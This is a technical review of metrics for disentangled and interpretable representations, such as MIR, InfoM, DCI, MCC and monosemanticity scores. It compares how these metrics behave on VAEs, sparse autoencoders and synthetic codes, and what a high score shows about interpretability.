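*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* compared the older metrics on more than 14,000 VAEs. These were of six types, trained on eight datasets at six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. On dSprites and two variants of it, most metrics ranked the VAEs similarly. The main exception was Ridgeway and Mozer's template score. On the other datasets, the metrics agreed only mildly.

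MIG and DCI disentanglement were among the pairs that agreed best, although the first measures compactness and the second measures modularity. The paper suggests that the two properties may be practically equivalent in VAEs. This may be because the VAEs had only ten latents and training could make some of them inactive, leaving few spare units. Networks with thousands of units may not show the same agreement.

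MIG and DCI disentanglement ranked two networks trained on Shapes3D in opposite orders. MIG was 0.66 for the first network and 0.33 for the second, while DCI disentanglement was 0.77 and 0.94. When the researchers varied one latent at a time, the generated images suggested that the networks were about equally well disentangled, or that the second was slightly better. Such scores would be expected if the second network divided some factors among several selective latents.

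These disagreements affect which network a researcher chooses. *A Sober Look* picked the settings with the best score on one metric, then compared them with randomly chosen settings on a new random seed. The chosen settings won or tied 82% of the time when compared on the same metric, but only 62% of the time on a different metric and the same dataset. Carbonneau and colleagues ranked 36 β-VAEs on each of two datasets and found that rankings from different metrics were often weakly correlated and sometimes negatively correlated, even when the metrics were meant to measure the same property.

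Neither study included MIR or InfoM. Hsu and colleagues later scored the same networks with both InfoMEC (their name for InfoM, InfoE and InfoC together) and DCI based on random forests. The table shows averages over Shapes3D, MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D.

| Network | InfoM | DCI disentanglement | InfoE | DCI informativeness | InfoC | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
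| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Quantised autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| InfoWGAN-GP | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

(BioAE is an autoencoder with the energy constraints of Whittington and colleagues. β-TCVAE penalises dependence between latents, VQ-VAE represents parts of the code with entries from a shared list, and InfoWGAN-GP learns by generating images and recovering the codes behind them.)

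The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. InfoM and DCI disentanglement both rank the quantised autoencoder first and the ordinary autoencoder last, but they differ on the size of the gap. The quantised autoencoder's InfoM is nearly double the ordinary one's (0.76 against 0.40), while its DCI disentanglement is about five times as high (0.59 against 0.12).

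Part of the difference comes from the formulas. If each unit split its information or importance among the factors at random, InfoM would average about 0.27 over the four datasets and DCI disentanglement about 0.18. The ordinary autoencoder scores above its random baseline on InfoM but below it on DCI, so the mutual-information and importance tables must differ too. The random forests spread importance more evenly over the factors than mutual information was spread. An InfoM of 0.4 and a DCI score of 0.4 are therefore not equally good results.

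The two metrics sometimes rank networks differently. On Shapes3D, VQ-VAE had a higher InfoM than β-VAE (0.72 against 0.59) but lower DCI disentanglement (0.40 against 0.61). One likely reason is that the evaluation of VQ-VAE used the index numbers of its codebook entries, which have no meaningful order. Mutual information is the same under any numbering, but a tree that splits on numerical cut-offs needs many more splits when the order is arbitrary.

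The metrics agreed least on compactness. Hsu and colleagues expected β-VAE and β-TCVAE to be more compact than the quantised autoencoder because both are trained with a penalty on dependence between latents. Their InfoC scores were higher, as expected, but the quantised autoencoder ranked first on DCI completeness. This difference is evidence in favour of InfoC only if the expectation was right.

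### The tests of Joshi and colleagues

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues published the most systematic of these comparisons. They defined the codes by formulas instead of training networks, so any wrong score had to come from the metric. Most experiments used 5 continuous factors, 1,000 samples and 5 random seeds. They wanted a metric's score to stay the same when the factors became correlated. The score should fall if the code lost information, but not if it left out only a redundant factor. Extra units should not change the score if the factors remained equally recoverable, and random codes should score near 0. None of the metrics met all of these requirements.

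**Correlated factors.** One code had a scaled copy of each factor, and another had linear mixtures of the factors. As the correlation between the factors increased, MCC rose for the mixtures until it was almost as high as for the pure copies, reaching 0.97. A simple case from their derivation shows why. If two units are both the sum of two factors with equal variance, the correlation of each unit with each factor is

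√((1 + ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the factors. MCC for these two factors is 0.71 when they are independent and 0.97 when ρ is 0.9, although neither unit separates them at all. MIR would be 0 in both cases, because each unit carries the same amount of information about both factors.

DCI disentanglement, by contrast, was near 0 for the mixtures even when the mixing was moderate, which made them hard to distinguish from a code without information. The correlation didn't affect R², but R² can't distinguish pure copies from mixtures even without the correlation.

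The appendix also reports metrics based on mutual information. With pure copies of at least five factors, MIG was about 0.8 when the factors were independent, although it should have been 1, and fell to about 0.2 when ρ was 0.99. Upward bias in the second-largest entry probably explains part of the shortfall in the independent case. For mixtures, InfoM rose and fell with DCI disentanglement but was lower, whereas in the networks of Hsu and colleagues it was higher than DCI. InfoM was undefined in the experiments with only two factors.

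The next codes copied some of ten independent factors perfectly and carried no information about the others. MCC remained at 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because it scores only the matched pairs. R² fell in proportion to the number of factors kept, as it should.

Joshi and colleagues proved that DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores both approach 1 as the sample grows, however many factors the code has lost. No unit has any importance for a lost factor, so that factor drops out of the weighted averages. The paper's overview accordingly lists a perfect DCI score with 9 of the 10 factors gone, but a later caption describes DCI as declining steadily in this experiment. The choice of predictor could explain the contradiction. When a lasso can't predict a factor, its weights for that factor are near zero, as the proof assumes. Common decision-tree software, however, rescales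 the importances to sum to 1 for every factor. A lost factor then counts as much as any other, and its importance falls on units that encode something else.

MIR also has the weakness described in the proof. Joshi and colleagues report that the metrics based on mutual information, including InfoMEC, declined as factors disappeared. MIG and InfoE should decline, because a lost factor adds 0 to both averages, but InfoM would not change if the mutual information were exact.

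They also tested codes that omitted a redundant factor. When the omitted factor was the cube of another, DCI and R² stayed near 1, but the metrics based on mutual information fell. When it depended jointly on two other factors, as voltage depends on current and resistance, every metric either did not reflect the omission or scored the code as though it had lost information.

Surplus units that were simply scaled copies caused no problems for MCC, DCI or R². When several units had to be combined to recover each factor, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many units as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many, while DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. MIG and InfoC should also fall, because the codes are less compact. The appendix groups InfoM with MIG and InfoC, but each unit still carried information about only one factor, so any decline in InfoM must be an estimation error.

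More worryingly, DCI disentanglement for linear mixtures rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although every unit still mixed the factors. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few lie close to each factor, and a predictor can use only those. MIR weights all active units equally, so adding more mixtures of the same kind should not raise it.

R² was stable for linear copies but fell sharply when the code contained nonlinear functions of the factors. The paper's overview describes R² as robust to surplus units, but its summary table lists it as failing this test.

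MCC did worst on codes unrelated to the factors, because the best match among many random correlations can be high by chance. Joshi and colleagues derived an approximate minimum score of √(2 ln m / n) for m units and n samples. The next table compares this minimum with their measurements for codes with as many units as factors. The calculated values are for ten units.

| Units per sample | Samples for ten units | Calculated minimum | Measured MCC |
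|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the problem depends on the ratio of units to samples, and they call MCC unreliable when that ratio is 0.1 or more. Their formula suggests that the ratio matters less in large codes. With 4,096 units and 8,192 samples, the ratio is again 0.5, but the calculated minimum is only 0.05. With the same number of units and 400 samples, it would be 0.2. The figure of 0.83 therefore shows the risk of using tiny samples, and large networks do not all score that high by chance. Measuring MCC on a random code of the same size, as the paper also recommends, avoids relying on either the 0.1 threshold or the formula.

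R² stayed near 0 for random codes, and DCI disentanglement was moderately too high when there were few samples. MIG and InfoMEC were also above 0.

The authors acknowledge that they did not test discrete factors, which InfoM is designed for. They also report in the appendix that the metrics based on mutual information performed poorly when each unit was a smooth nonlinear function of one factor, although exact mutual information would be unaffected. The tests therefore show how InfoM performs with small samples of continuous factors, but are less informative about datasets such as Shapes3D.

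### Which metric to use

Someone who wants to label individual units needs a measure of modularity, either MIR, InfoM or DCI disentanglement. InfoM is easier to compute when the factors are discrete, and its information table does not depend on how a predictor chose among similar units. DCI with trees is a useful check for continuous factors because it needs no bins. If InfoM and DCI rank two networks differently, comparing the information table with DCI's importance table will show which units cause the difference.

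MIG is more relevant to someone who wants to control a factor by changing a single unit, since copies of that factor elsewhere in the code could counteract the change. They also need a modularity score, because the only unit that encodes shape may also encode size.

MCC suits a researcher whose theory predicts that a network will recover each factor in a separate unit. Joshi and colleagues consider it reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many units as factors, and the sample is large enough. R² and explicitness are the right choice if the researcher only needs to know whether the factors can be read from the whole code.

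Joshi and colleagues recommend R² when the factors are correlated. R² is a good check that the information is present, but it is just as high for a thoroughly mixed code, so it can't replace a modularity score. Conditional InfoM is the closer substitute if the factors are discrete and there are enough samples. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are now useful mainly for comparison with older papers that report no other metric.

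For codes with more units than factors, Joshi and colleagues advise using several metrics and comparing the scores with those of a code that has equal numbers of units and factors. The randomly rotated copy described earlier is another suitable control, since it has as many units as the original code and should have the same R².

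## What a high score shows about interpretability

Calling a unit interpretable can mean any of four things:

- *Dependence*: the unit's activity depends statistically on one listed factor and not on the others.
- *Meaning*: a person can say what the unit's activity means.
- *Use*: the network relies on the unit for that factor when it produces its output.
- *Stability*: the unit keeps its meaning on new data.

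MIR and InfoM use only the units' activity and the factor labels. A high score is therefore direct evidence only of statistical dependence between that activity and the chosen factors. Experiments have tested whether the other claims follow from this dependence, with mixed results.

### What MIR was built to show

Whittington and colleagues built MIR to measure dependence. In their simplest test, the input was a rotated version of six independent variables, and the network had to output six new mixtures of them. The hidden layer had 188 neurons, so many neurons could share one of the variables. The neurons became selective only if the network had all three constraints: nonnegative activity, low activity energy and low weight energy.

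The constraints also seem to have made the neurons more informative. In the example information tables, the colour scale goes up to 0.6 for a network without constraints and to 2.25 for one with them. MIR alone would not show this difference.

A sparsity penalty, which keeps most neurons' activity near zero, did not make neurons selective for the six factors, but it did make them selective for categories, only one of which can be present at a time.

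In networks with five hidden layers, every layer became selective when the inputs were linear mixtures of the factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones became selective. A high MIR for one layer is therefore not evidence about the others.

The current version of the paper corrects one of the two theorems behind these experiments. The corrected theorem concerns data x that are a linear mixture of hidden factors e. The neurons' activity z is a linear function of the factors, and a linear readout of the neurons reproduces the data exactly:

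x = De

z = Me + b

x = Wz + c

The factors are independent and have mean 0, equal variances and the same range, from −a to a. The columns of D are orthogonal and equally long. Activity is never negative, and the sum of the squared readout weights in W is fixed. Among all networks that satisfy these conditions, in those with the lowest average activity energy, each neuron depends on at most one factor, and each factor has at least one neuron that depends on it.

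The reason, as explained earlier, is that mixed neurons need a higher baseline. A neuron that adds 0.8 times one factor to −0.6 times another has the same variance as a neuron that copies one factor. But its lowest value before adding a baseline is −1.4a instead of −a, so it needs a baseline of 1.4a to stay nonnegative. That baseline takes almost twice as much energy (1.96a² instead of a²).

The published version of the theorem did not require activity to be a linear function of the factors, and without this condition it is false. A counterexample has two factors and four neurons, which carry the positive and negative parts of the factors' sum and difference. This code reproduces the data exactly with half the energy of the best linear code. Each neuron carries equal information about both factors, so MIR would be 0. For nonlinear networks, the evidence that the constraints lead to selective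 neurons is therefore experimental.

In the linear case, the theorem also links a neuron's dependence on a factor to how the network uses that neuron. The proof implies that in the most efficient networks, a neuron's outgoing weights are proportional to its factor's column in D, so changing the neuron changes the predicted data just as changing the factor would. This follows from the energy limit and the exact prediction. A high MIR doesn't imply it, because the MIR would be the same if the readout ignored the neuron.

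### From a factor to a description

If the factors have names, a high share for one of them suggests a label for the unit. A unit with a share of 1 for colour is a colour unit, but that label can be too vague to be useful. In the invented dataset, a unit that is on only for red carries 0.54 bits about colour, and a unit that is on for red, green, purple and grey carries 1 bit. Both have a share of 1, but the red detector is much easier to describe, even though it carries less information.

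A unit can also be labelled with a factor when it fails to distinguish some of that factor's values, as with the hue latents that did not distinguish the two sides of the colour circle. Plotting a unit's average activity for each value of its preferred factor would reveal both problems without any new data.

Conversely, a unit with a low score can have a simple meaning. A unit that is on only for large red squares carries information about colour, shape and size. Its rescaled share is 0.25 under MIR and almost exactly 0 under InfoM, although "large red squares" is enough to describe it.

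### Changing a latent and watching the image

The direct way to test how a model uses a unit is to change the unit and see what happens to the output. Hsu and colleagues encoded an image, moved one latent in steps across its usual range, and generated a new image at each step. Their quantised autoencoder had an InfoM of 0.78 on Isaac3D, and each of its latents consistently changed one factor, or sometimes two, without affecting the others. BioAE, the earlier method with the highest InfoM on this dataset (0.63), produced images that changed more erratically, and many were of poor quality.

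Smaller entries in the information table also corresponded to visible effects. In a β-TCVAE trained on Shapes3D, one latent had a high normalised entry for the object's scale and a lower one for its shape. Changing this latent consistently altered the scale and occasionally the shape. In the quantised autoencoder trained on MPI3D, many latents had low entries for the position of the robot arm, and changing them moved the arm rarely or slightly. One latent changed the camera height in two of the images, and a different latent changed it in a third.

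These results support inferring use from dependence, but autoencoders are a favourable case because the decoder gets all its information about the image from the latents, and training rewards it for reproducing every factor. Even so, two inactive latents with substantial information had no visible effect. The researchers also judged the changes by eye, on a few images per dataset. An evaluator could instead use a classifier to read the factors from the generated images, tabulate each latent's effect on each factor, and compare that table with the information table.

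### Steering features in language models

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a table of this kind for two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The units were features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a network's activations as a longer list of features, with only a few active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from that list.

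A grammar generated about 380,000 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could make two concept values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often in the training data.

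The study did not compute MIR but did compute DCI disentanglement, which measures the same property. Disentanglement was high for every type of SAE tested, so most features were informative about only one concept. Completeness was low because each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed ten features to reach its full accuracy.

From the high disentanglement, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a feature would affect only its own concept. For each concept value, such as past tense, they chose the feature most correlated with it. They set this feature to five times its maximum activity and ran the rest of the network. Classifiers on the final layer then measured how much the log-odds of every concept value had changed. The selectivity of a feature is

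selectivity = |change in target value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

The sum excludes the target, so selectivity can exceed 1. The table gives the mean over features, with the highest value in brackets.

| SAE type | Correlation between concepts in training | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
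| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

(A Top-K SAE keeps only the most active features for each input, and an SSAE learns from the differences between pairs of inputs.)

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the target accounts for 20% of the total change, and 0.84 means 46%. These percentages are the counterpart of the preferred-factor share, but they measure effects rather than information. Although they are low, steering was somewhat selective. If it changed every value equally, selectivity would be only 0.11 to 0.14, because the other concepts have seven to nine values in total.

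When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect on the target was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The side effects therefore came from the individual features rather than from interference between them.

One likely reason for the gap between disentanglement and selectivity is that they depend on different parts of the SAE. The encoder determines when a feature is active, which is all an information table or DCI can measure. Steering adds the feature's decoder vector to the network's activations, and later layers may respond to that vector in several ways. Mueller and colleagues also cite earlier work that found almost no overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output.

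The experiment is a limited test of use. Five times the maximum activity is far outside a feature's normal range, and gentler steering might avoid some side effects. Steering also shows what a feature can do, but removing the feature would make it easier to judge how much the network normally relies on it. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that changing a selective unit will have a selective effect.

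### New combinations of letters

A score computed on data the network was trained on does not test whether the score would hold on new data. Hsu and colleagues, for example, trained each network on an entire dataset and computed InfoM on 10,000 images from the same dataset.

Bianchi and colleagues directly tested the connection between MIR and new data. They trained β-VAEs on 11,904 images of words of one to five letters, each A or B. The words varied in position and letter spacing. They then selected the models for which no other model was better on both reconstruction loss and MIR.

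Each test checked whether the model could reproduce certain images left out of its training. A separate classifier, trained to recognise all 62 words, measured whether the reconstructed word was legible and correct. Most of the selected models were more than 90% accurate for words in new locations. The models did worse on words longer than any they had seen in training, often reproducing only four letters of a five-letter word.

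New combinations of letter and position were the hardest, and one model was close to chance on them. If the training data never had a B in fifth place, for example, models tended to put an A there instead.

The researchers also changed each latent of one of the better models in turn. One latent moved the word vertically but also changed some letters. Another sometimes added letters, and a third sometimes replaced one letter with the other. None of the 32 latents controlled the letter in one position without affecting anything else.

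Among the selected models, the correlation between MIR and accuracy on new combinations was 0.13 (p = 0.26), which implies about 75 data points. If those points were independent, a true correlation above about 0.35 would be unlikely, but a weaker one would still be possible.

The choice of models may also have weakened the correlation. If no model beats another on both criteria, the models with a higher MIR must have a worse reconstruction loss. Poor reconstruction lowers accuracy on the test, which could cancel out a benefit of selectivity. Comparing models with equal reconstruction loss would be fairer. Mahon and colleagues did find that selectivity for single factors was associated with better generalisation, but mostly on one dataset.

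The study therefore shows that choosing models partly for their MIR is not enough to achieve generalisation, but it doesn't prove that selectivity is useless for generalisation. A model's MIR may also come mostly from factors that are easy to separate. For example, if the list of factors includes the word's location, units selective for location can raise the average even when no unit separates a letter from its position.

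An evaluator with labels for the new data can test stability more directly by recomputing the information table and checking whether each unit has the same preferred factor. A unit that follows colour in one dataset and size in another could have a share of 1 in both.

### Features without known factors

Ordinary text and photographs don't come with the complete list of factors that MIR requires, and an SAE may have thousands of features for things that no dataset labels. To measure whether such features are *monosemantic*, meaning each responds to a single concept, researchers can instead generate synthetic data, as Mueller and colleagues did, use whatever concept labels exist, or measure how similar the inputs that activate a feature are to one another. For language models, another common method is to have an AI model describe a feature and then test how well the description predicts the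 feature's activity on new text.

In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the outputs of three image models and scored the features using both image similarity and class labels. The *Monosemanticity Score* (MS) is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, as measured by an image model. *Class purity* is the proportion of those images that belong to the feature's most common class, out of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet dataset. The weighted version gives more weight to images that activate the feature more strongly. The table shows the results for ordinary Top-K SAEs with 32 active features per image.

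| Image model | MS | Class purity | Weighted class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.290 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
| ViT | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0.417 |

The ViT model comes last on MS and first on weighted purity, so the two measures are not interchangeable. They were more consistent about which training method was best. A Top-K SAE discards the activity of all but the top features for each image. Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on this discarded activity, counting only features that the SAE kept for at least one image in the same training batch. MS for ViT rose to 0.474 and class purity to 0.384, with no loss in reconstruction quality. In nearly every case, SAEs trained with this penalty on ImageNet also had a higher MS than ordinary ones on a different dataset. This is some evidence that the improvement is stable, but it doesn't show that individual features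 keep their meaning.

Class purity, like MIR, depends on labels. A feature for fur would have low purity because many animal classes have fur. MS avoids labels but depends on the image model used to measure similarity. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3. With CLIP, even a feature active on random images would score about 0.5.

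Their alternative, the *Tversky Monosemanticity Score* (TMS), needs neither labels nor a second model. It describes each image by the set of SAE features that are active on it, where active means above the feature's average in training. For every feature, it takes pairs of images that activate the feature and measures how much their sets overlap:

overlap = number of features active on both images / number active on at least one

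The average overlap is the feature's score. If one image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 3, 4 and 5, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4.

With DINOv3 as the measure of similarity, the correlation between TMS and MS was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases. Filus and Pokuciński also removed the features that a classifier relied on most for a given class and measured the drop in its accuracy. For image models like CLIP, which represent all images as fairly similar, TMS was a better indicator of this drop than MS.

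However, TMS and MIR can rank codes in opposite orders. Suppose an SAE for the invented dataset has one feature for each of the 8 colours, 4 shapes and 2 sizes. Every feature concerns a single factor, so MIR is 1. But two red objects often differ in shape and size, so they share only some of their active features, and the average TMS is 0.42. If the SAE instead has one feature for each of the 64 kinds of object, two images that activate the same feature have identical sets of active features. TMS is then 1, while MIR is 0.25 and InfoM is almost 0.

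TMS and MIR differ in what they count as one concept. TMS is higher when features match recurring kinds of input, such as large red squares, while MIR is higher when they match properties that vary independently, such as redness. A high monosemanticity score therefore can't replace a high MIR, or vice versa.

### Comparing with a random dictionary

Sparsity alone can make features look specific. In experiments by Jacquier and colleagues, MS for ViT on ImageNet fell from 0.346 to 0.155 when the number of active features per image rose from 32 to 128.

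In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) measured how much of the apparent specificity comes from sparsity. They studied AlphaEarth, which summarises a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre patch of land in 64 numbers. Their SAEs converted these numbers into 1,024 features, with about 16 active per patch. They also trained a comparison SAE with a *frozen decoder*, whose vectors stayed at their random starting values while the encoder learned.

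They compared the features with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water, forest and cropland. A feature matched a group if its activity could separate patches inside the group from patches outside it with an AUROC of at least 0.65. (AUROC is the probability that a random patch from the group ranks above a random patch from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. The researchers also accepted features that ranked the group below the rest.)

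| | Original 64 numbers | Trained SAE | SAE with frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical number of matching groups | 12 (median) | At most 1 for 88% of features | At most 1 for 89% of features |
| Features that match any group | – | 136 of 672 | 234 of 974 |

(The totals exclude features that did not separate any class better than chance.)

The frozen decoder did as well as the trained one on this measure because most features in both SAEs matched no group, which counts as "at most 1". If a feature is either on or off, its AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often it is on inside the group and outside it. Reaching 0.65 takes a difference of 30 percentage points, but the average feature is active on only 1.6% of patches.

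Training did improve other results. The trained SAE left about 3% of the variance in the original numbers unexplained, compared with 22% for the frozen one. It also scored slightly better on two monosemanticity measures from another study. Benson and colleagues cite similar findings for language models and recommend reporting interpretability scores alongside those of a frozen baseline.

They did not compute MIR, which has no threshold that would automatically reward rare activity. But rarely active features tend to have small entries, which are more prone to estimation bias, so a frozen decoder would be a useful baseline for MIR on sparse features too.

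### The case for using the score

The main practical advantage of MIR is that it takes little compute. Running 10,000 inputs through the network once gives the activity of every unit, and the rest is counting or finding nearest neighbours. Changing each of 1,000 units on just 1,000 inputs would take a million runs. MIR also needs no human judges once the labels exist, so anyone with the same data and settings can reproduce the result.

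MIR is also better at refuting claims of selectivity than at confirming them. Suppose someone looks at the images that activate U4 most strongly and concludes that it responds only to size. In the information table, U4 has 0.6 bits about colour, as much as about size. If the estimate is sound and the factors are independent, U4 must depend on colour too. Adding factors to the list could not remove that entry, but it could reveal that a unit that looks selective also depends on other factors.

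In experiments by Whittington and colleagues, networks with only some of the constraints had a low MIR, which is good evidence that those constraints were not sufficient in the tested setting. This conclusion did not require any judgement about what the neurons meant.

However, the network may still use a unit with a low share. For example, it might rely on U4 only for size and ignore the unit's information about colour. To study use, an evaluator can compute the information table for all units and then intervene on those with a high share and enough information. Some units with low scores are also worth testing, because the units that best detect a factor may not be the ones that control the output.
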